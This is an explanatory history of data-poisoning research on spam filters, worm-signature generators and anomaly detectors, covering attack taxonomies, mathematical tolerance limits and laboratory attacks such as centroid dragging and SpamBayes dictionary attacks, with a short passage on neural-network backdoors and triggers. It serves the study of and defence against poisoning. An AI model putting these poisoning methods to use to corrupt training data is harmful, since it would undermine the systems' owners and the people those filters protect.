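# Data poisoning in the early 2010s and why it was hard to detect or reverse

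## How learning systems of the early 2010s took in data from strangers

A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written out by a programmer, so anyone who supplies examples gains some influence over the result. Data poisoning is the placing or altering of such examples so that the system later behaves as an attacker wants. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against learning systems, dates the earliest demonstrated poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. Their targets included spam filters, detectors of hostile network traffic and programs that generate malware signatures. Almost all the evidence from before 2016 comes from mathematical proofs and laboratory experiments, and few attacks on services in operation are documented.

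Attackers could poison training data because many learning systems of the period trained on material that strangers sent, posted or uploaded. The systems often had to use this material, since a spam filter, for example, soon stops catching the newest spam if it never trains on it.

### Training, testing and retraining a spam filter

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. To build one, a developer labels old messages "spam" or "legitimate" and uses them as training data. The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), started with about 4,000 messages of each class and used a program to count the words in them, including those in headers and formatting code. The counts revealed clues that few people would have thought to write into a rule. For example, "ff0000", the code for bright red, indicated spam as well as any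 pornographic term did.

In another essay Graham gives a simple version of the counting rule. For each word, the program takes the share of spam messages that contain it and divides by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of legitimate messages. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its score is

$$\frac{200/1000}{3/500 + 200/1000} = 0.971$$

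When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines their scores into one probability that the message is spam. The word scores are the filter's parameters, the numbers in a model that are set during training and determine its outputs.

Many other classifiers have no such direct recipe, and training them means searching for the parameters that fit the examples best. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual form of the search as

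$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here *X* is the training data, *x* a message and *y* its label. Ω is the set of candidate classifiers, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output *f(x)* is from the label. The last term penalizes complicated classifiers, with weight λ. Training selects the classifier with the smallest total. Every example enters the sum, and nothing in the formula depends on who supplied it.

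The developer tries the filter on a test set of labelled messages kept out of training and counts the false negatives (spam that gets through) and false positives (legitimate messages that the filter blocks). If the error rates are low enough, the developer deploys the filter on live mail.

Mail changes over time, partly because spammers reword their messages to get past the filter. The usual response is to retrain the filter, computing its model again from a collection that includes recent messages. Graham's program went back through the user's mail at intervals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining as typical of classifiers for spam, viruses and network intrusions. Some systems updated themselves continuously, which is called online learning. Online learning adapts quickly, but *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson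 and colleagues, 2006) points out that it lets an adversary shape each successive change, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

Retraining is also vulnerable in a less obvious way, because the current model often selects or labels some of the data used to train its successor. If a filter wrongly sends a message to the spam folder, the user is unlikely to find and correct the mistake, and it can become a training example in the next round. Huang and colleagues warn that an adversary can use this loop to turn a weak attack into a strong one over many rounds. They considered secure retraining an open problem. Keeping all the old data makes a model harder to shift, but also slower to follow legitimate changes.

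### The routes in

Email was the most open route, since anyone who knew an address could send a message to it. The attacker's main difficulty was getting the message into the training data. Barreno and colleagues thought this was realistic in many cases because systems commonly trained on all available mail.

Large web mail services also collected labels from their users. *Yahoo! SpamGuard* (Libbey, 2004), a set of slides by Yahoo! Mail's anti-spam product manager, describes how the service used "This is spam" and "This is not spam" reports to continually update each sending machine's reputation. The service had tens of millions of users, and its accounts were free and easy to discard. The slides list "gaming issues" beside the feedback. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reported that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from compromised accounts.

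Microsoft's Hotmail was more selective about who could label messages. Rounthwaite, of Microsoft, described a collection of more than two million messages sent to Hotmail accounts between April and June 2003, which a hundred thousand volunteers had classified by hand. According to *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, a trade-press article in ClickZ, nobody could apply to take part. Microsoft instead sent invitations at random to holders of accounts at least six months old. The stated purpose was to reduce bias for or against spam, but the same rule would also have made it slow and uncertain for a spammer to place accomplices on the panel, although spammers could still write the messages that the panel labelled.

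Network traffic reached training data with even less supervision. One detector proposed for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that join smaller networks, modelled the normal volume of traffic on each link and raised an alarm at departures from it. Nobody labelled its training data. In the version that Huang and colleagues examined, the operator retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic, so anyone able to send packets across the network contributed to its model of normal traffic. Autograph, a research system that wrote rules to block computer worms, first picked out machines that behaved as if they were infected, chiefly by scanning the network for other machines, and then derived rules from the traffic they sent. An outsider could therefore get Autograph to train on his traffic just by scanning the network.

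Makers of security software sought out hostile material. Biggio and Roli describe gathering fresh examples for retraining from honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable online services set up to attract new spam and malware. Everything a honeypot collects comes from outside, mostly from people with bad intentions. Antivirus companies also drew on VirusTotal, a website where anyone could upload a suspicious file.

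Research on images and language relied on the web. The builders of ImageNet, the collection behind much of that decade's progress in recognising objects, found candidate pictures through search engines and paid online workers to check what they showed. Researchers trained language programs on news archives, Wikipedia and general web crawls. Biggio and Roli worried that corrupting ImageNet could affect many systems, because developers built networks already trained on it into their own products. They presented this as a hypothetical and cited no case of it.

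### Adding data, changing data and choosing labels

These routes gave outsiders different powers. Huang and colleagues describe two models of an attacker's abilities. In the insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a small number of examples. A spammer, for instance, can write any message but can get only a limited number into the training data, so such an attack is measured by how many messages it needs. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but each only slightly.

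The backbone detector shows how a stranger can alter data without breaking into anything. Each of its training examples recorded how much traffic the links carried from many senders during one period. An attacker could not add a period, but he could raise the totals in existing ones by sending extra packets, up to the capacity of the links. Huang and colleagues assumed that he could neither delay other people's traffic nor falsify the measurements. Editing stored records at will is a much greater power and usually requires an insider or a break-in. Wikipedia is a partial exception because it invites strangers to change text that others have written.

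An attacker who can supply training data cannot always choose its labels. Barreno and colleagues note that when people label the data carefully by hand, it is sometimes safe to assume that the attacker has no control over the labels. Huang and colleagues applied this to a spam filter serving one person or a small organisation. The user has no reason to mislabel mail on purpose and is hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate, but it is much easier to get the user to mark an odd message full of ordinary words as spam. The protection is weaker on a web mail service, where some of the people pressing the report button may be spammers.

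An attacker can poison a filter even when every label is honest. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words. The recipient correctly marks the harmless message as legitimate, and a filter that only counts single words will then rate the pitch as less likely to be spam. The trick works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it would be difficult with a word as strongly associated with spam as "Viagra".

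### The assumption that an adversary breaks

Minimising errors on old messages is useful only if new messages resemble them. Many learning methods therefore assume stationarity, meaning that training data and future data come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of message in the same proportions. This is never quite true of email, because the mix of messages drifts, but an adversary can deliberately choose whichever change does the most harm. A related assumption is that the examples are independent of one another, and an attacker violates it by composing a hundred messages to work together. Huang and colleagues call violations of stationarity the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

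An attacker can manipulate the inputs to a trained model or the data used to train it. Evasion means changing an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer may misspell incriminating words or pad a message with innocent ones, which leaves the filter's parameters unchanged. Poisoning changes the training data and therefore the parameters, so it can affect how the filter treats messages the attacker never touched.

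The counting rule makes the difference easy to see. Suppose that a client's surname occurs in 1 of 500 legitimate messages and in none of 1,000 spam messages. Its score is 0, strong evidence that a message is legitimate. A stranger now sends ten junk messages containing the surname, and the user correctly throws them in with the spam. At the next retraining the surname occurs in 10 of 1,010 spam messages, and its score rises to

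$$\frac{10/1010}{1/500 + 10/1010} \approx 0.83$$

The filter then counts the client's surname as evidence against the next genuine letter that mentions it. These numbers are invented, and a real filter would weigh the surname together with other words. A developer who discovers an evasive message can label it, add it to the collection and retrain. After poisoning, the developer must first find the ten messages, because retraining on the same collection brings the fault back.

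### The classification of Barreno and colleagues

By 2006, Barreno and colleagues had classified these attacks along three axes. Their 2010 paper kept the axes and gave an example of every combination.

The taxonomy's influence axis separates poisoning from other attacks. A causative attack acts through control over training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits or probes the existing model. "Poisoning" and "evasion" later became the common names, although some exploratory attacks are not strictly evasion. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, from 2012, uses the causative and exploratory categories alongside the word "poisoning".

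The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which make a system let through what it should catch, from availability attacks, which make it fail its legitimate users. Specificity is a continuous scale in the paper, running from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a handful, to indiscriminate ones, which seek any error within a broad class. All the examples below are the paper's hypothetical attacks on a spam filter.

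| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, targeted** | Train the filter to pass one spam message prepared in advance | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| **Causative, indiscriminate** | Train the filter to pass any one of many variants of a spam message | Train the filter to block a large part of all legitimate mail |
| **Exploratory, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam message | Forge one person's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |
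| **Exploratory, indiscriminate** | Try disguises on many spam messages and use whichever get through | Do the same to any of several inboxes |

The meaning of "availability" shifted between papers. In 2006 it referred to attacks that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. In the 2010 version it referred mainly to false positives, so blocking a single message could count as an availability attack. Biggio and Roli use the term in a sense close to the older one, for poisoning that aims to cause as many errors as possible. In that sense, an attack on one message is better described as targeted.

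An attack's position on these axes affects how likely it is to be discovered. An indiscriminate availability attack is conspicuous and may even depend on being noticed. Huang and colleagues suggest that a spammer could benefit if a user tired of losing real mail turned the filter off. They demonstrated this type of attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. A targeted integrity attack changes the outcome for one message, so it may barely affect an error rate measured over thousands of others. Barreno and colleagues judged failures that users do not notice to be potentially more dangerous than those that drive users away.

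The scheme classifies possible attacks but doesn't show how often each type occurred. Huang and colleagues observed in 2011 that the known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, or evasion. A developer of the time who watched mainly for disguised spam was responding to the attacks on record.

This vocabulary did not include backdoors, a form of poisoning that became prominent later. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, known as the trigger. Researchers began using the term for neural networks only in 2017. (A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, whose parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections.) That year, Biggio and Roli listed "backdoor" and "trojaning" attacks as recent work and classed them as poisoning against integrity. In the version they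 describe, the attacker publishes a corrupted, already trained network. Other developers adopt it, often after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The attacker can later set off the planted error, for instance by marking a stop sign so that the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. The 2006 classification could include such an attack, but in 2017 Biggio and Roli still called work on poisoning deep networks, those with many layers of units, preliminary.

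The meaning of "large model" has also changed. A large neural network in 2012 had tens of millions of parameters, while the largest now have hundreds of billions or more. Graham's filter had one score for each word in its training messages, and retraining it meant recounting the words in about 8,000 messages.

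## Mathematical results on how much bad data a learner can stand

In the worked example of the counting rule, ten junk messages were enough to turn a client's surname into evidence of spam. Researchers had partial mathematical answers to the general question of how much bad data an attacker needs long before 2010. Some results set a limit for every possible learning algorithm, while others show how far each poisoned example moves one simple algorithm.

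A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks that nobody has thought to test in an experiment. But it applies only to the learner and attacker described in its assumptions, which may not resemble any real system.

### A limit for every learning algorithm

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples. A true rule divides messages into two classes, and the learner receives random, correctly labelled examples of each. It succeeds if it very probably produces a rule whose error rate is below some target ε in both classes. It must do this for any true rule in a known family, however common each kind of message is. A year later Valiant added errors to the model by giving each example a probability β of being corrupt, where a corrupt example can be anything.

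Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a conference paper of 1988 that appeared in full in 1993, worked out how large β can be. They had faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment in mind as well as malice. Since nobody can predict what form such errors will take, they assumed the worst: an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the true rule, the mix of messages and the internal state of the learner. Against this adversary, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once

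$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error rate of 5%, the limit on bad data is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. This limit applies to almost any family of rules worth learning, and more data or computing power doesn't raise it.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Each has four kinds of message, A, B, C and D. In both situations, A is always spam and makes up 95% of spam, while B is always legitimate and makes up 95% of legitimate mail. C is spam and D is legitimate in the first situation, and the reverse is true in the second.

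If C is the spam, then 100 honest examples of spam contain, on average, 95 of A and 5 of C, and the attacker adds 5 of D labelled as spam. If D is the spam, the honest examples contain 95 of A and 5 of D, and the attacker adds 5 of C. Either way, the learner sees 95 of A, 5 of C and 5 of D labelled as spam. The attacker does the same to the legitimate examples, so they also look identical in both cases. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 5% of each class. Calling both C and D spam doesn't help, because one of them makes up 5% of legitimate mail. The attacker has supplied 5 of every 105 examples, or 4.8%, and collecting more examples at the same rate wouldn't help the learner tell the two cases apart.

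Random labeling mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. If a careless user flips 30% of the labels at random, most copies of a given example still carry the correct label, so the learner can recover the rule by collecting more copies. Kearns and Li cite Angluin and Laird's earlier result that some families of rules remain learnable when almost half the labels are flipped at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) draws the same contrast and still treats the share of adversarial examples as essentially a lower limit on the error rate any learner can achieve.

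In principle a learner can get fairly close to the limit. Kearns and Li show that a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements with a large enough sample will meet the target if β is below ε/4, which is 1.25% for a 5% target. But finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computing. Getting closer also takes more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a malicious share that falls short of the limit by Δ needs at least on the order of

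$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where *d* measures how rich the family of rules is. When the first term dominates, halving the gap quadruples the data required.

The fast algorithms used in practice tolerate far less. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, from 2011, studies linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Earlier fast methods withstood a malicious share of only about εγ, where ε is the target error rate and γ is the margin, the width of the gap between the two classes relative to the size of the data. With a 5% target and a margin of 0.01, that is 0.05%, ignoring constant factors, or roughly a hundredth of Kearns and Li's limit. The 2011 paper describes an algorithm that tolerates somewhat more. It also proves that no method that minimises a convex loss can match this algorithm.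 Many standard classifiers use convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, because they are easy to minimise.

Learning from a single class is also more fragile. For rules that require a particular combination of yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li prove that a learner given only positive examples can tolerate only a malicious share below ε/(*n* − 1), where ε is the target error rate and *n* is the number of features. With 101 features and a 5% target error rate, the limit is one example in 2,000. Anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic also learn from a single class, although their rules usually take a different form.

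These figures are not predictions of how a particular filter will behave. The proof of the 4.8% limit assumes an unusual mailbox, in which rare kinds of message occur in exactly the proportions the attacker needs. A filter for ordinary mail might tolerate 10% bad data, and a badly designed one might fail at 0.1%. The limit also applies to the error rate over all messages, which a targeted attack may barely change, so a learner can meet Kearns and Li's standard and still block one client's letters.

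### Why one value can move a mean but not a median

How much damage a few bad examples do depends largely on how the algorithm combines its training data. A simple illustration is an attacker who can add numbers to the list 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14.

| Attacker adds | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| One value of 1,000 | 176.7 | 12.5 |
| One value of 1,000,000 | 166,676.7 | 12.5 |
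| Four values of 1,000 | 451.1 | 14 |
| Five values of 1,000 | 506 | 507 |

An attacker can move the mean as far as they like by adding a single value, because each value affects the mean in proportion to its size. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted list, so adding one value shifts it by half a position, however extreme that value is. To move the median outside the range of the legitimate values, the attacker must add as many values as there are legitimate ones.

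Statisticians call a measure with this property robust. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a robust version of the backbone traffic detector, built by researchers at Berkeley. A simpler precaution is to keep the mean but exclude any value that lies too far from it. A single absurd value then has no effect, and the attacker has to move the mean gradually with values that the system accepts.

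### Dragging the centre of an anomaly detector

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how quickly an attacker could do this to one type of detector. The detector looks for abnormal requests to a web server, which may be attempts to break in. It converts each request into a point in space, for instance by counting the short sequences of bytes in it. During training, it averages the points for *n* normal requests to find their centre, **c**. It then accepts a new request if its point lies within a fixed radius *r* of the centre, and raises an alarm otherwise. Several intrusion-detection systems used this method, partly because it requires little computation.

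Normal traffic changes, so the detector keeps learning. Each accepted request enters the average and moves the centre slightly, while rejected requests have no effect. The radius doesn't change. Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain in the journal version of the paper that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that if the detector learned the radius, attackers could poison that too.

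Suppose an attacker has an exploit, a request that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code, and it lies outside the accepted region. He cannot alter stored data, but he can send harmless requests that the detector accepts. These pull the centre towards the exploit until the exploit falls within the radius. This is a causative integrity attack in Barreno and colleagues' terms.

The attacker should place each poisoned point on the straight line from the current centre **c** towards the exploit, at distance *r*, the edge of the accepted region. The detector would reject a point any further out, a nearer point would move the centre less, and a point off the line would move it partly sideways. If **a** is the unit vector towards the exploit, the best point is **c** + *r***a**. Each point moves the centre, so the attacker can place the next one a little further along.

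#### Keeping every point

If the detector never forgets anything, its centre is the average of all the points it has accepted. Suppose it has accepted *m* points so far. Adding the best attack point gives a new centre of

$$\frac{m\mathbf{c} + (\mathbf{c} + r\mathbf{a})}{m+1} = \mathbf{c} + \frac{r}{m+1}\,\mathbf{a}$$

The first attack point therefore moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points the total movement is

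$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \approx r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

where the logarithm is a slight overestimate. Turning the formula round, a shift of *D* radii takes about *n*(*e*<sup>*D*</sup> − 1) points, so the attacker's work grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph first obtained this result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, a shorter conference paper, call it "surprisingly optimistic".

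#### Keeping a fixed number of points

Kloft and Laskov doubted that a working detector could keep everything, since old traffic would eventually swamp the new. They studied a detector that gives each accepted point the same weight, 1/*n*, however long it has been running. In effect, it removes one copy of the current average whenever it adds a new point. The best attack point then changes the centre to

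$$\mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}\big((\mathbf{c} + r\mathbf{a}) - \mathbf{c}\big) = \mathbf{c} + \frac{r}{n}\,\mathbf{a}$$

Every attack point moves the centre by the same amount, so *i* points move it by *r* · *i*/*n*. With 1,000 original points, the two laws give these approximate costs:

| Shift needed | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
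| 0.18*r* | 197 | 180 |
| 1*r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2*r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3*r* | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5*r* | 147,413 | 5,000 |

An attacker needs more than six times as many poisoned points to cause a shift of 3*r* when the learner has unlimited memory rather than limited memory, but barely more to cause a shift of 0.18*r*. Small shifts matter in practice because the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested lay less than 0.18*r* outside the accepted region.

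A detector could instead discard its oldest point or a random one, but the attacker's progress would still be proportional to the number of points he sends (on average, in the random case). Kloft and Laskov also simulated discarding the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the collection varied. With 100 starting points and 500 attack points, the attacker's progress was again linear, and the centre moved faster when the data had more dimensions. In many dimensions, even the most similar stored point can be far away, so replacing it still shifts the average considerably. With 100 dimensions, this rule was less secure than removing the average.

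#### Adapting and resisting

A detector that keeps all its past data, like a spam filter that keeps all its old mail, is as slow to follow legitimate changes as it is to follow an attack. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. With a window of 10,000 points rather than 1,000, the attacker needs 30,000 points for a shift of 3*r*, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adjust to legitimate changes.

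### Capping the attacker's share of traffic

The calculations so far assume that every point arriving during the attack comes from the attacker. On a working server, ordinary requests also arrive and pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov modelled this by assuming that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and otherwise from normal traffic whose average is the original centre.

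Suppose the centre has already moved *D* radii. An attack point pushes it forward by *r*/*n*, while an ordinary point pulls it back by *Dr*/*n* on average. The further the centre has moved, the stronger the pull back becomes, and the two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*. The expected shift therefore never exceeds

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The attacker can move the centre by at most about 0.053*r* with 5% of the traffic, 0.25*r* with 20%, and *r* with half. With a window of 1,000 points and a 5% share, the centre covers about 94% of the possible distance in the first 3,000 arrivals, and on average it won't pass the limit however long the attack continues. To reach a target *D* radii away, the attacker needs a share of at least *D*/(1 + *D*), or 75% for a shift of 3*r*. This formula has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit because both describe the point at which the ratio of bad examples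 to good ones reaches a certain value.

This calculation ignores a complication. As the accepted region moves, some ordinary requests fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from them. The attacker's share of the accepted points then rises and the centre moves faster. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary requests that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a ceiling α, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating for a while. With this protection the expected shift is at most

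$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic and a ceiling of 0.5%, the bound is about 0.058*r*, only slightly more than before. The proof also requires ordinary traffic to be spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail for some versions of the detector.

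The remedy has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before training on it. They also count an attack as failed if it halts updating, although an attacker who only wanted to stop the detector from adapting would have succeeded.

### The test on recorded web traffic

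Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 requests at random from 145,069 recorded over ten days. They used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit, as the hostile requests and adjusted them to resemble the site's normal traffic in other respects. They simulated the attack in a laboratory using this recorded traffic and did not attack a detector in service.

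In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the new traffic. The detector started with 250 requests and discarded the stored point most similar to each new one. Every exploit eventually got through, and the attacker never had to send more than about 35% of the original number of points, which is fewer than 90 requests. The centre moved at about half the speed the theory predicts for removing the average. Kloft and Laskov put this down to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests.

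Those approximations would affect an actual attacker too. Most points in the space don't correspond to any valid sequence of bytes, and finding the closest valid sequence is computationally very hard. Kloft and Laskov instead joined pieces of genuine requests together, which made the poisoned requests long and, as they admit, conspicuous. They proposed hiding the added pieces in a part of the request that web servers are supposed to ignore. An operator who looked at the size of requests might have noticed the attack even though the detector accepted every poisoned request.

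They next calculated what share of traffic each exploit would require, starting from 1,000 normal requests and a radius that gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The exploits lay between 0.058*r* and 0.179*r* beyond the edge, so they would require between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic. They checked the prediction by simulating a poisoning attack for the exploit that required the largest share, against a detector that removed the average. The attack failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded when he had 16%.

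Kloft and Laskov argue that such a share could be impractical to reach on a highly visible site, because the attacker would have to compete with so many ordinary visitors. That is plausible for a large site, but a limit expressed as a share of traffic protects quiet sites much less, including the one they recorded. That site received 145,069 requests in ten days, or about 14,500 a day. If that was typical, an attacker would have needed to add roughly 840 requests a day for the easiest exploit and 2,600 for the hardest, which one ordinary computer could send in minutes.

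### What the attacker knows

All these results assume a very well-informed attacker. Kearns and Li's adversary knows everything except the learner's future random choices, and they show that the limit still holds if he knows those too. Kloft and Laskov's attacker knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre throughout the attack. They justify the first assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, the security rule that a system should remain safe even if its opponents know how it works. They justify the second by noting that anyone who can observe traffic to the same server can collect much the same data and compute nearly the same centre. An outsider who can send requests but can't see other people's would find the attack harder.

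Assumptions that favor the attacker make a guarantee stronger. If a perfectly informed attacker cannot succeed with 14% of the traffic, a less informed one cannot either, and Kloft and Laskov note that underestimating the attacker would have been the more serious mistake. But the same numbers are too low as estimates of how much data a real attack would need. The figure of 3,000 points for a shift of 3*r* applies to an attacker who places every point perfectly. Later proofs that some backdoors are undetectable rely on an even more generous assumption, that the attacker carries out the training himself.

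Much less was known about attackers with little information, and in 2016 *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* described their ability to cause provable harm as largely unstudied. It considers an attacker who sees neither the training data nor any parameter of the distribution it comes from. It gives examples of simple attacks that work even then, which keeping the training data secret would not have stopped.

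## Attacks on real software and recorded network traffic

From 2004 onwards, researchers also tested poisoning on working programs by feeding them doctored mail or traffic and measuring how their behaviour changed. A group at Berkeley did the two most detailed studies. One was on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The other was on a detector of abnormal traffic, which the group tested on records from an American backbone network. In all these experiments, the researchers attacked their own copies of the software and harmed no outside service or its users.

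### The first demonstrations

Discussions of "Bayesian poisoning" in the early 2000s mixed up poisoning and evasion. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the spam filter POPFile that he had presented in 2004. In the first, he padded a short spam message with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 padded messages to one user, each with a hidden remote image that signalled if the message arrived. He used those signals to train a second filter, which identified a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile. Both attacks were evasion because they aimed to get a message past the filter.

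Graham-Cumming distinguished such attacks from those that turn innocent words into evidence of spam. As an example of the second kind, he cited Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who in 2004 added common English words to the spam in a filter's training data. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one of their tests and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming then tried his own poisoning attack. Many filters score a word by the share of all spam that contains it, so an attacker can lower the score of every incriminating word by adding large amounts of irrelevant spam. He sent 341,700 messages, each containing one random eight-letter string, to a filter that trained on everything it received, using its own classifications as labels. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.80% to about 97%, and 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages got through. He concluded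 that Bayesian poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

An attack that took much less effort followed within months. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes recorded only whether a word occurred in a message. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" 1,000 times to a spam message that POPFile had caught. POPFile rated "one" as very slightly more typical of legitimate mail than of spam, at 0.536 against 0.464, but the repetition multiplied the odds that the message was legitimate by (0.536/0.464)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>62</sup>, and the message got through.

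The user then completed the attack by correcting the mistake, because marking the message as spam added 1,000 to the spam count for "one". Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three such messages, padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected POPFile each time. The filter then classified as spam a short, friendly email that it had previously accepted. They had chosen the three words to match that email, which was the only one they tested, but they thought a spammer sending hundreds of messages could choose the same words by chance. They also pointed out that limiting how often a word counts in a single message would defeat the attack.

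Other researchers attacked programs that write signatures, the rules that security software uses to recognise computer worms. Chung and Mok attacked one such program, Autograph, using a machine that first behaved as if it were infected and then sent traffic that resembled legitimate requests. Autograph wrote rules that blocked the legitimate requests.

In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for worms that change form with each copy. Some of its signatures required several byte strings to be present together. If an attacker puts the same irrelevant strings into every early copy of a worm, the signature will include them and miss later copies that lack them. They also proposed putting strings from innocent traffic into worm samples so that the program would block innocent traffic. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues noted in 2008 that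 this second attack had not been evaluated on a real system. In 2006, Perdisci and colleagues also misled signature generators by mixing deliberate noise into the traffic the generators learned from.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues chose SpamBayes because it relied entirely on machine learning and was already familiar to researchers. For each word, it counts the training messages that contain it. Suppose that the training data holds *N*<sub>s</sub> spam messages and *N*<sub>h</sub> legitimate ones, and that the word occurs in *n*<sub>s</sub> and *n*<sub>h</sub> of them. The raw spam score is

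$$P = \frac{N_h n_s}{N_h n_s + N_s n_h}$$

This is the same ratio as in Graham's rule, written differently.

Take a word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails. Its raw score is 0. An attacker sends 100 emails containing the word, and the user correctly labels them as spam. The word now occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam emails, and its raw score becomes

$$P = \frac{5000 \times 100}{5000 \times 100 + 5100 \times 20} \approx 0.83$$

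A common word's score is much harder to change. The last column below shows a word that initially appears in 1,000 of the legitimate emails and 500 of the spam emails. Both words are invented.

| Attack emails | Raw score of the rare word | Raw score of the common word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

SpamBayes then adjusts the raw score so that one or two sightings of a word don't settle the matter. If the word has occurred in *n* training messages altogether, the adjusted score is

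$$q = \frac{0.5 + nP}{1 + n}$$

The attack raises the rare word's adjusted score from 0.02 to 0.83, so the adjustment gives almost no protection here. The adjustment matters for a word seen only once or twice, because it keeps that word's score closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using a statistical test devised by R. A. Fisher. If it uses *k* words, it calculates

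$$S = 1 - F_{2k}\left(-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln q_i\right), \qquad I = \frac{S + 1 - H}{2}$$

Here *F*<sub>2*k*</sub> is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, and *H* is calculated like *S*, but with 1 − *q*<sub>i</sub> in place of *q*<sub>i</sub>. *S* measures the evidence for spam, *H* measures the evidence for legitimate mail, and *I* is the final score. By default, SpamBayes marks a message as legitimate if *I* is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. If a message had only ten usable words and the attack had raised each word's score to 0.83, *I* would be about 0.99.

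Two features of this design help an attacker. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding one word to an attack email doesn't weaken the effect of another. It also considers only the words in a message, and many of those are rare words whose scores are based on few occurrences.

### The dictionary attack

The simplest way to exploit this is to send emails containing as many words as possible. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, almost any legitimate email contains words that the filter now associates with spam. Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack. In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, it is an indiscriminate causative availability attack.

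Nelson and colleagues limited the attacker to writing the body of an email, not its headers, and assumed that the user would always correctly label the attacker's emails as spam. Some users train the filter only on messages it got wrong, and the researchers thought that an attacker might be able to design emails that the current filter would misclassify.

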